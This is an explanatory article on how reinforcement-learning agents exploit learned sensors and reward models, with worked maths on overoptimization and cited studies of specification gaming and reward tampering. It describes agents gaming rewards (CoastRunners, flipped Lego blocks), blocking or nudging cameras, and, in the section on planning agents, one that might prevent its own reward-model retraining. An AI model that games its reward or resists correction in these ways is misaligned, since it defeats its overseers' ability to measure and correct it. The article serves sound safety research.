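# How reinforcement-learning agents exploit learned sensors and reward models

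## How learned modules come to compute an agent's reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, gets better at a task by trial and error. The agent receives a number, the reward, as it acts, and training changes it so that it collects more reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but a kitchen robot has no score, so its designers must build a system to compute the reward, increasingly from neural networks that process camera images. These networks make mistakes, and training on their output tends to push the agent toward situations where the mistakes increase its reward. The reward then rises even though the task remains undone.

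### From the world to the reward

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a tray. The *state* is everything about the world that matters to the task, such as where the cup and the tray are and whether the gripper is closed. The robot has no direct access to the state. It receives an *observation*, which here is a camera image and readings from its joints. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that searches a cluttered room for a toy. The toy's location is part of the state, but the observation is only the view from the robot's wrist camera.

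An *action* is a command to the motors, for example a small movement of the hand. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network whose parameters training adjusts, and a *rollout* is one recorded run of the policy in its environment. The first rollouts of an untrained cup robot are mostly flailing. After each batch of them, the learning algorithm changes the policy so that actions followed by more reward become likelier. Formally, as Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, set it out, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

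r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number from 0 to just under 1, makes later rewards count for less. Whatever the designers want from the robot has to reach the algorithm through r.

For the cup, r comes out of a chain. Light from the scene reaches the camera, which produces an image. A *learned sensor*, meaning a trained model that turns raw input into an estimate of the world, outputs the cup's position relative to the tray. A *reward model*, a trained model whose output serves as the agent's reward, turns that estimate into a number; in simpler systems a fixed formula does this job. The learning algorithm then updates the policy. In symbols,

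reward = R(f(o))

where o is the observation, f the learned sensor and R the reward model or formula. Suppose the cup stands 30 centimeters from the tray and f outputs 3. R pays for 3, and the update has only that payment to go on.

Guzey, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards*, built a chain of this form to teach a four-fingered robot hand from a single video of a person doing the task. One ready-made vision model finds the object, such as a small music box, in the first frame, and another tracks a set of points on it through the rest of the recording. These two models make up f. R is plain arithmetic. It averages how far the points have moved since the first frame and returns the negative of the difference between that average and the same quantity in the human video. After about an hour of practice with this reward, the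 hand could open the music box.

In many other systems, a single network computes the reward directly from the image, combining f and R. The same terms apply to both designs. The *proxy reward* is the reward used in training. The *true reward* measures what the designers want and is not used in training. A *false positive* is a failure that the sensor or the reward model scores as a success.

### Why designers use learned modules

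Writing a program that recognizes a cup on a tray from pixels is hard, because it has to find the cup in any light and from any angle, then decide whether the tray is holding it up. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, list what earlier projects used instead: thermal cameras to follow poured liquids, motion-capture systems to follow objects, and accelerometers to tell whether a door was open. Each new task needed new equipment, and a robot trained this way could not easily learn outside the laboratory.

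People recognize success at a glance, but training involves too many states for them to judge each one. A training run on a real robot passes through tens or hundreds of thousands of states, and Singh and colleagues asked their user about only 25 to 75 of them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They trained a model on human judgments covering less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions and used it to compute the reward for the rest. A learned reward is therefore almost entirely extrapolated from a small sample of human judgments.

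Learned rewards have become more attractive as robots take on more tasks, because each task adds to the work of designing rewards by hand. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) count 114 methods that use large pretrained models to evaluate robot behavior.

### The main kinds

All these modules output a number, but the number measures different things in different modules. Liang and colleagues sort their 114 methods by what the number measures, because a probability that the task is done and a preference between two attempts can look alike but mean quite different things.

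A *success classifier* is a network trained on images labeled as success or failure to output the probability that a new image shows success. Singh and colleagues, whose robot learned tasks such as pushing a mug onto a coaster, used the logarithm of that probability as the reward because it often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained one yes-or-no classifier per task and gave reward only on completion. With human demonstrations and corrections, their robots reached near-perfect success rates on almost all tasks within 1 to 2.5 hours, so a learned reward can work very well.

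A *tracker* follows an object, or points on it, from image to image. A *pose estimator* also outputs the object's orientation, so a formula can distinguish an upright cup from one on its side. Neither module's output specifies what counts as success, so R has to define it.

A *vision-language judge* is a large model trained on images and text. It takes an instruction and images from the rollout and returns a verdict or a grade, so a new task needs only a new instruction. The RoboReward models grade a finished attempt from 1 to 5. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) uses an existing model, without further training, as a yes-or-no verifier.

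A *progress estimator* estimates how much of a task is complete. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a success signal at the end cannot show whether a given movement advanced the task, changed nothing or undid earlier work. In simulated tests by Lee and colleagues, policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's own reward, while those trained on a learned success-or-failure reward did markedly worse. Progress is harder to estimate than success because it depends on history. A cup standing on the table may be one the robot has not touched yet or one it has already dropped off the tray.

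A *preference model* learns from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a network so that its total reward over each clip predicted the choice. The method suits behavior that people can recognize but would struggle to define, such as a simulated robot's backflip.

A *novelty model* rewards observations unlike earlier ones. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for an agent playing Pokémon Red. The program stored shrunken copies of past screens and gave a reward whenever the current screen had no close match among them. A *goal-distance model* compares the current image with a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a tray, and gives more reward the closer the two are in the network's internal representation. *Self-supervised rewards* come from the agent's own data or from unlabeled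 recordings, with no outside judgment of success.

### Errors, wrong requests and exploitation

Researchers worried about agents earning reward in unintended ways before most of these modules existed. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called this reward hacking and listed it among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. In their running example, an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes closes its eyes. They argued that such cases have general causes beyond careless design. A robot can check the state of an office only through imperfect perception. A reward that refers to an abstract concept will probably need a neural network, which may give far too high a value to some of its many possible inputs. And a physical object, such as a sensor, has to compute the reward, so the agent could tamper with it.

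The term covers failures that call for different remedies, and the cup robot can suffer all of them.

Training does not reinforce every error. Suppose f goes wrong whenever a cloud passes the window, and R then rewards some failed attempts. The cloud comes and goes whatever the arm does, so these false positives don't favor any action over another. The reward gets noisier and learning probably slows down, but the policy still moves the arm toward the tray. Errors that withhold reward from real successes are also a problem, but the policy can't gain reward by seeking them out. Singh and colleagues attribute classifier exploitation to false positives because training draws the policy toward states with high scores, so the errors it encounters are scores that are too high.

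A reward can also be computed correctly but fail to measure what the designers want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Human players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect racing. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, yet under the game's own rules it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

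Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a similar case in robotics in *Specification gaming*. The designers wanted the agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. A more accurate sensor would not have prevented either failure. Nor would it stop a robot that is rewarded for contact between a cup and a tray from knocking the cup over onto the tray.

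*Exploitation* is behavior that training reinforces because a learned module misjudges it. The module has to err in the agent's favor, and the agent's own actions have to be able to cause the error. For example, suppose a placemat next to the tray is the same color as the tray, and the sensor f reads a cup on the mat as a cup on the tray. If the mat is easier to reach, a few early rollouts will end there by accident and collect full reward, and each update will make that outcome more likely. The sensor has not become worse, but the policy now produces the situation it misreads more often.

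Researchers can test whether a failure comes from exploitation or from a wrong request by replacing the learned module with an exact measurement and training again. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CriticHack* with a simulated robot that had to open the middle one of several drawers. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. Training on Robometer, a learned visual reward model, raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion, from the same starting policy and with the same optimizer, raised success by 13.9 points and changed wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, which was within the margin of error. The increase in wrong-drawer failures therefore came from the reward model, not the task. Exploitation can also grow alongside real improvement,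 so a rising success rate is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

The test is harder to apply to reward models trained on human judgments, because people also make mistakes. Krakovna and colleagues list faulty human feedback and poor generalization as separate reasons such a model can be inaccurate. A model that reproduces a labeler's mistake is arguably computing what was requested, but the request was wrong.

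### Misread states and manipulated sensors

The robot that leaves its cup on the placemat has reached a state for which f gives the wrong output, even though the camera works as intended and the image is accurate. In *sensor manipulation*, the agent instead changes what the sensor receives. The robot might hold its forearm in front of the lens, so that f has to estimate where the hidden cup is and the estimate happens to earn reward, or it might nudge the camera until the tray appears to lie under the cup. More labeled images of placemats may well fix the first problem, but retraining can't recover the position of a cup that the image doesn't show. For that, the designers will need a second camera or a rule that withholds reward when the view is blocked.

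Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make the distinction exact. They write the observation at time t as Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ describes how the features that matter to the task show up in the observation. Some variation in Θ is normal, since a robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows. Tampering with the reward's input begins when the agent pushes Θ outside the range the designers intended. An agent that merely visits states with undeservedly high reward leaves Θ alone. (Rewriting the reward program itself is, in their scheme, a separate problem.)

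Their toy example is a grid world in which the agent earns reward for the diamonds visible in a goal area. By stepping on a certain tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to its own view, like taping a picture to a camera lens. It earns the most by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal. The restriction to task-relevant features is needed here because a camera with a picture taped to its lens still shows whatever is in front of it. Only the link between the image and the real diamonds has broken. In practice, drawing the boundary takes some judgment, as with a simulated claw that seemed to grasp an object because it hovered between the object and the camera.

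The strength of the incentive to tamper depends partly on whether the policy and the reward use the same camera. If they do, an agent that blocks the camera also loses the view it needs for its next actions. If the reward has a separate camera, the agent can block it and keep that view, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that the incentive is then stronger.

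## Why optimization seeks out a reward model's errors

A policy can exploit its reward model without encoding any information about the model's weaknesses. Training reinforces rollouts with high scores, and a high score is more likely than an average one to include an error in the agent's favor.

### Selection favors overestimates

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect for people who choose between options by estimating their value. In the paper's example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and picks the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, but the chosen one is 0.85 too high on average, because the highest estimate is the one with the largest positive error.

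More candidates make the overestimate larger. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives its average size, when one evaluator scores N items and the top scorer wins, as

√(V(1 − λ)) · m_N

where V is the variance of the evaluator's errors and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 0.85 for three draws and 2.5 for a hundred. λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. If errors and real differences vary equally, λ is one half, and half of the winner's lead over the average item is error. The other half is real, so picking the top scorer still beats picking at random.

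Selection does harm only if the highest-scoring outcomes are worse than those scoring slightly lower. Suppose the cup robot's starting policy puts the cup on the tray in 5 percent of rollouts, and the reward model scores these successes 0.90. In another 2 percent, the cup ends up on the placemat, a false positive that scores 0.95. The remaining 93 percent are plain failures and score 0.10.

If we draw N rollouts and keep the one with the highest score, without any training, the result is a success only when the batch contains at least one success and no false positive. The probability of this is 0.98ᴺ − 0.93ᴺ, which is 5 percent with one rollout, peaks at 44 percent with 24, and falls to 13 percent with 100. With 100 rollouts, the selected rollout is a false positive the other 87 percent of the time.

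### How training reweights rollouts

An idealized version of reinforcement learning has an exact solution. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the starting policy produces the rollout τ, π(τ) the same probability under the trained policy, and r(τ) the rollout's score. The *KL divergence* measures how far the trained policy's behavior has moved:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(τ) log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)]

It is zero when the two policies behave identically. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

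(expected score) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where β is the price of moving. Designers often add this penalty as a safeguard, but here it mainly serves as a dial: a large β means weak optimization and a small β strong optimization.

To find the maximum, define a new policy

π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π\* into the objective turns it into β log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π\*. Each rollout's new probability is its old probability times exp(r/β), renormalized. The true reward appears nowhere in the formula.

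When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. An outcome's probability then changes by a factor of about

1 + (mean score of the outcome − mean score of all rollouts)/β

so under weak optimization an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its mean score exceeds the overall mean. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived this condition for language models that learn to agree with users' mistakes, and Luo and colleagues applied it to robots. The cup robot's overall mean is 0.157, far below both 0.90 and 0.95, so successes and false positives both grow at first. A false positive doesn't have to outscore a success to spread. It only has to outscore the plain failures that make up most of the rollouts.

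This explains the drawer experiment, in which successes and wrong-drawer failures rose together. Robometer gave the starting policy's successes a mean score of 0.64 and its wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the mean for all rollouts was 0.32. Shapira and colleagues tested the condition on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then drew several responses to each question from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of draws grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the rest.

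Applied to the cup robot, the full formula gives these outcomes:

| β | Successes | False positives | Plain failures | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 5% | 2% | 93% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 10% | 4% | 85% | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 54% | 28% | 18% | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 48% | 52% | under 1% | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 98% | under 1% | 0.95 |

The mean score rises throughout the table, while the success rate rises and then collapses. At first, almost all the gain comes from reducing plain failures, which score 0.80 less than successes and quickly become rare. Once they are nearly gone, the mean score can rise further only by replacing successes with false positives, which score 0.05 more. The ratio of false positives to successes is 0.4 · exp(0.05/β), so it grows slowly at first and then very quickly as β falls.

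The success rate peaks at about 61 percent, near β = 0.13. At that point, the mean score of all rollouts reaches 0.90, and successes no longer score above average. The weak-optimization rule therefore holds throughout training if we compare each outcome's score with the current mean instead of the starting mean.

Luo and colleagues also observed the collapse. In a restricted version of the drawer task, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, each of which produced its own mix of outcomes. With one of their two optimizers, the policy concentrated on the sequences that Robometer scored highest. Wrong-drawer failures became dominant, and the success rate fell in both training runs.

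An outcome's mean score can be a poor guide to how strong optimization will change its frequency. Suppose one in a thousand of the cup robot's plain failures scores 1.00 instead of 0.10, perhaps because of a reflection. The mean score of plain failures stays at about 0.10, and at β = 1 they still become less common. At β = 0.01, these rare high-scoring failures make up 87 percent of all rollouts. Shapira and colleagues show in general that a few very high scores can make training increase a behavior it would otherwise reduce.

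The formula only redistributes probability among rollouts that the starting policy can already produce. In a neural network, an update that favors one rollout also changes the probability of similar ones. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a first-order description of full training, which also creates new behavior.

### Why accuracy on a fixed dataset promises little

If a score above 0.5 counts as a verdict of success, the cup robot's reward model correctly classifies about 98 percent of the starting policy's rollouts. After training at β = 0.01, it correctly classifies about 2 percent of the new policy's rollouts. Its accuracy falls because the rollouts have changed, while its parameters have stayed the same. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The cause is usually a change in the environment, as when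 a model trained only on summer images is used in winter light. Here training itself causes the shift and moves the data toward the model's errors. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes overoptimization, training past the point where more proxy reward brings less true reward, in terms of distribution shift: the reward model learns from the starting policy's output but has to score the output of a policy that moves steadily away from it.

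Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on the resulting error. The average gap between score and true reward on the new policy's rollouts is at most

C · ε

where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data. C measures the shift: take the ratio of each rollout's new probability to its probability in the training data, square it, average over the training data, and take the square root. C equals 1 if nothing has shifted. For the cup robot, ε is about 0.17 if a success is truly worth 1 and everything else 0. At β = 0.01, C is about 7 and the limit 1.2, which rules out nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual gap is 0.93.

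Fluri, Lang and colleagues address this mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). Luo and colleagues cite the paper for the result that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how much less true reward a trained policy earns than the best available policy.

Low error is enough if every rollout that any policy could produce makes up at least some share m, above zero, of the training data. C then cannot exceed 1/√m, so a small enough ε guarantees a small gap. But a robot with a camera has so many possible rollouts that m is practically zero. For any ε above zero, however small, a kind of rollout that makes up a share ε² of the data can have an error of 1 without pushing the root-mean-square error above ε. Strong optimization can then make that kind of rollout the policy's usual behavior.

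Making false positives rarer helps less than one might expect. If they made up 0.01 percent of the cup robot's starting rollouts instead of 2 percent, the reward model would be 99.99 percent accurate, but under the formula, false positives would still overtake successes, at β ≈ 0.055 instead of 0.008. Making them 200 times rarer raises the optimization needed only about sevenfold, because frequency enters the formula as a multiplier and the score enters in the exponent.

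### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when an imperfect proxy can be safe under any amount of optimization. They call a proxy *hackable* if moving from some policy to another raises expected proxy reward but lowers expected true reward, and *unhackable* otherwise.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth a reward of 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either definitely cleans or definitely skips each room. It gives no reward for the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

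The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. One policy might always clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy reward is 1 for the first policy and 0.9 for the second, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies that may randomize, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy as the true reward does and those that value all policies equally. The proof is short for policies that may choose at random between policies at the start and then follow the chosen one throughout. Such a mixture can follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. Its value rises steadily with λ under both rewards, so any other policy ties with some mixture under the proxy and with some mixture under the true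 reward. If these are different mixtures, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, which makes the proxy hackable. An unhackable proxy must therefore rank all policies as the true reward does, unless it values them all equally.

The result still holds when policies are limited to those that earn nearly the maximum proxy reward, but not when they are limited to a finite list. For any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, some useful unhackable proxy exists. This is little help to designers, because a neural network policy has continuously adjustable probabilities.

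The theorem rules out a blanket guarantee, but it does not imply failure. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked, because their definition counts every misranked pair of policies, including policies that training would hardly ever reach. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Such a policy would have low proxy reward and high true reward, which is enough to make the dishwashing proxy hackable but is no reason for concern.

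### Extreme errors

The cup robot's scores cannot exceed 1. When scores have no upper limit, the outcome depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X the error. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Earthquake damage and stock returns are examples. Other distributions, such as the normal, are *light-tailed*.

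They proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy earns as much proxy reward as one likes while its KL divergence from the start is as small as one likes. The construction leaves behavior almost unchanged, but in a fraction c/t of rollouts it aims for scores above some huge value t. This adds at least about c to the mean score and costs roughly

(c/t) · log(1/p)

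in KL divergence, where p is the starting probability of scoring above t. (The exact expression subtracts a smaller logarithm.) Suppose c = 1 and t = 1,000. If p falls off as 1/t³, a heavy tail, the cost is about 0.013. If p falls off as exp(−t), the cost is about 0.99. Raising t drives the first cost toward zero but leaves the second near 1. When the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with so little KL divergence can hardly differ from the starting policy in true reward. Its proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while its true reward stays where it began.

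Light-tailed errors can lead to the opposite result. If the error X and the true reward V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then true reward also grows without limit as β approaches zero. An extreme total is then unlikely to come from the error alone, so selecting for high totals also selects for high true reward.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 responses from a chatbot, and also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The results mostly looked light-tailed. The best input from the search was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of responses would have required over 13 units of KL divergence and raised the mean score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so more exploitable ones may exist.

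The independence assumption is less likely to hold. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and true reward explains why researchers have measured overoptimization in reward models that appear light-tailed. In their example, true reward V is normally distributed with variance 1. When V is between −1 and 1, the proxy has a normal error with mean zero and variance 4, and otherwise it is exact. The proxy is unbiased at every value of V, but the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre outcomes because only these can have large errors. Strong selection therefore brings the expected true reward back to zero.

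The cup robot's errors depend on the true reward too, since only failures can be false positives. A success probability or a grade from 1 to 5 has a maximum, so the heavy-tailed case cannot occur, but a collapse still can, as the table shows.

### When an imperfect reward still works

Many learned rewards work despite their errors, so not every error leads to collapse. Much of the controlled evidence comes from language models trained on problems with an automatic checker, such as a program that compares the answer with a key. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 such studies and concluded that whether the policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

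A short calculation shows how much random error, such as the false positives from a passing cloud, training can tolerate. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects right answers at rate b, whatever the answers contain. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one a, so the advantage of being right is

J = 1 − a − b

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that learning succeeds when J is positive, stalls when it is zero and reverses when it is negative. As long as J is positive, noise mainly changes how long learning takes. In the programming experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates from 5 to 40 percent lowered the peak true score only from 0.892 to 0.851. Tolerance to noise varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report that one model collapsed when 30 percent of its rewards were flipped, even though J was still 0.4.

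Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker with deliberate errors. When the checker passed every response containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and otherwise mostly reasoned correctly, but their accuracy leveled off below that of models trained with an exact checker. When the word was "python", the models wrote imitation code followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in this case was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with an exact checker.

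The formula explains the plateau well. A yes-or-no checker gives a false positive the same score as a success, so reweighting leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If the cup robot's false positives scored 0.90, the same as its successes, the success rate would level off at five sevenths, about 71 percent, as optimization got stronger. If they scored 0.85, the success rate would approach 100 percent. A reward model can therefore make many mistakes and still be a good target, provided its highest scores go to real successes.

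The "python" collapse needs a further explanation, since those false positives also scored no higher than correct answers. Egashira and colleagues measured how often a phrase appeared before training and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average. They found that common phrases led to collapse when they appeared mostly in worse responses, because rewarding the phrase also reinforced the bad reasoning around it, and to a plateau when they appeared mostly in better ones.

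Rare phrases that accompanied bad responses faded because correct answers earned reward more reliably and displaced them, but those that accompanied good responses could still spread along with the correct reasoning. Overall error rates did not predict these results. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one on either side. Restricting this tolerance to one side halved the checker's errors but made the outcome worse, apparently because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

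Rare errors also have less opportunity to affect a finite training run than the idealized formula implies, because training can reinforce only the rollouts that occur. Luo and colleagues used 5,040 rollouts per run. If a policy produced a certain false positive once in 10,000 rollouts, and training did not make it more likely, such a run would have a 60 percent chance of never containing it.

### Agents that plan against their reward model

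Rarity gives less protection against an agent that plans. Suppose the cup robot has a model of how the world responds to its movements. It can simulate many rollouts, score each with the reward model and carry out only the highest-scoring one. A search through a million simulated rollouts would turn up that one-in-10,000 false positive about a hundred times before the arm moved. A better planner can search more widely, so the danger grows with the agent's ability.

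Planning also weakens a natural remedy, which is to label new rollouts and retrain the reward model as the agent learns. An agent that learns by trial and error usually produces clumsy versions of an exploit first, and people can label them as failures. A planner may carry out a complete exploit on its first attempt. Designers can correct the reward model afterward, which is enough if the result is a cup on a placemat but too late if the result is irreversible. The agent might even foresee the retraining and find that preventing it scores higher under the current reward model.

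An agent that could read the reward model's parameters could search more directly, by computing which inputs receive the highest score and then looking for actions that produce them. When researchers similarly adjust an image until a classifier's score for "dog" is as high as possible, the result does not look like a real dog.

The argument depends on the agent planning to maximize the reward model's output. Trial-and-error training does not ensure this, since it may produce a policy made up of habits that earned reward in the past. The agent's model of the world also has to be accurate enough for the simulated exploit to work in reality. The main uncertainty is how reward models behave far from their training data. A reward model that stayed accurate across every state the planner could reach would have no errors to exploit, and one with small errors there might still give its highest scores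 to states that people like. Either requirement is much stronger than accuracy on familiar images, because a single reachable bad state that scores higher than all the good ones is enough for the planner to go wrong.

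## Robots trained on learned visual judgments of success

The cup robot and its placemat are invented, but researchers have recorded the same pattern in robots trained on camera images. In the most informative experiments, researchers also measured exactly what the robot did, so they could compare the learned score with the true result.

### How images and an instruction become a score

A success classifier outputs the probability that an image shows success. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability, an image rated 0.9 earns −0.1 and an image rated 0.01 earns −4.6. A small change in the image can make the classifier's output jump from one extreme to the other, so the robot gets no signal that it is getting closer to success. Singh and colleagues smoothed their classifier by also training it on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion.

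Vision-language reward models also take an instruction, and some of them compute a similarity. One network turns the images into a list of numbers u, another turns the instruction into a list v, and the reward is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Nothing in this calculation checks whether the task is finished.

Others give a grade. RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues trained from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL, grades a video of a finished attempt from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for a result that meets every requirement. Internally, it gives each grade k a probability p(k). Luo and colleagues turned these probabilities into a reward between 0 and 1:

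r = (Σ k · p(k) − 1) / 4

A probability of 90 percent for grade 5 and 10 percent for grade 4 gives a reward of 0.975.

*Robometer* (2026) introduced a general-purpose reward model of the same name, which learns from comparisons between robot recordings. In their experiments, Luo and colleagues gave the model the instruction and eight evenly spaced frames from one camera, and used its estimated probability of success at the last frame as the reward.

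### Early success classifiers

According to Singh and colleagues, labeling failures in advance prevents a policy from exploiting a success classifier only if the examples cover the entire state space. A person can include only the failures they think of.

In 2019, researchers studied this problem on a real robot arm that had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into a gap on a shelf. They supplied 80 images of success for each task. Policies trained on a fixed classifier failed all ten trials on every task. When the classifier kept learning during practice and treated the robot's own images as failures, the success rate was 0 percent for the mug, 100 percent for the cloth and 60 percent for the book. When the system also occasionally asked a person questions, all three tasks reached 100 percent.

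The zero success rates alone don't prove exploitation, because a robot can also fail when its reward gives too little guidance. On two of the three simulated tasks in the same paper, training failed in most runs even with a true reward given only for success. But the robot and the learning algorithm stayed the same when performance recovered, so the fixed classifier caused the failures, either because it gave false positives or because its scores were hard to learn from.

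### Why false positives do more harm than false negatives

Random false positives and false negatives equally reduce the advantage of a correct answer. False positives can do more harm when most attempts fail and the errors have something in common. Suppose a robot succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts, and its classifier misjudges 5 percent of successes and 5 percent of failures. The false negatives remove 5 percent of the deserved rewards. The false positives make up 4.75 percent of all attempts, so they are almost as common as the successes. If they all end with the cup on the placemat, training reinforces that outcome about as strongly as real success.

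Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, compared the two kinds of error in games where the built-in reward is rare: the survival game Crafter, the Atari adventure Montezuma's Revenge and a navigation task in the grid world Minigrid. They first showed how easily similarity scores go wrong. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so the lists of numbers that represent them may be close even though the results differ. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may earn reward for just picking up the tool. The scores stayed high when the researchers reversed recordings, negated instructions or swapped the order of steps.

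Agents trained with the similarity reward did worse in Minigrid and Crafter than agents that received only the game's own reward. In Minigrid, agents scored 12.4 and 19.4 with two versions of the similarity reward and 24.9 without it. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with the similarity reward collected reward for falling off cliffs.

Huang and colleagues tested the effects of missing and false rewards separately. They used the game's internal data to build a reward function that rewarded every subgoal, then made two faulty versions of it. One withheld the reward for a share of the subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at locations covering the same share of the map. The false rewards lowered the final score more than the missing ones did.

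Huang and colleagues treat a reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal. If the goal is worth 1 and lies n steps away, the agent's position is worth γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a position 10 steps from the exit is worth 0.90. But if the agent was credited with a key it never picked up, it has to go back for it. The exit may then really be 60 steps away, which makes the position worth only 0.55. Huang and colleagues derived an upper limit on how far such an agent can fall short of the best policy. Estimates that are too low leave this limit unchanged, while estimates that are too high can raise it, which makes a worse result possible but not certain.

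The experiment has a weakness, because removing the reward for a subgoal and adding small rewards across the map do not introduce equal amounts of error. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their long tasks with rare rewards may exaggerate the harm, and that rewarding partly correct behavior sometimes helps an agent explore.

The proposed remedy gives a reward only once, when the similarity passes a high threshold, and reduces it for instructions that the model very often marks as fulfilled. With one of the two similarity rewards, the remedy raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 37.5 but lowered the Crafter score from 9.4 to 8.0, so stricter rewards can evidently also remove useful guidance.

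### Vision-language judges on robots

Collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successes, which makes it hard to train a model to recognize failure. Lee and colleagues created examples of failure and partial success by keeping the video of a success and changing the instruction. For example, they labeled a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot as a failure at cleaning the pot and a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. They also cut videos short, before the task was finished. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades.

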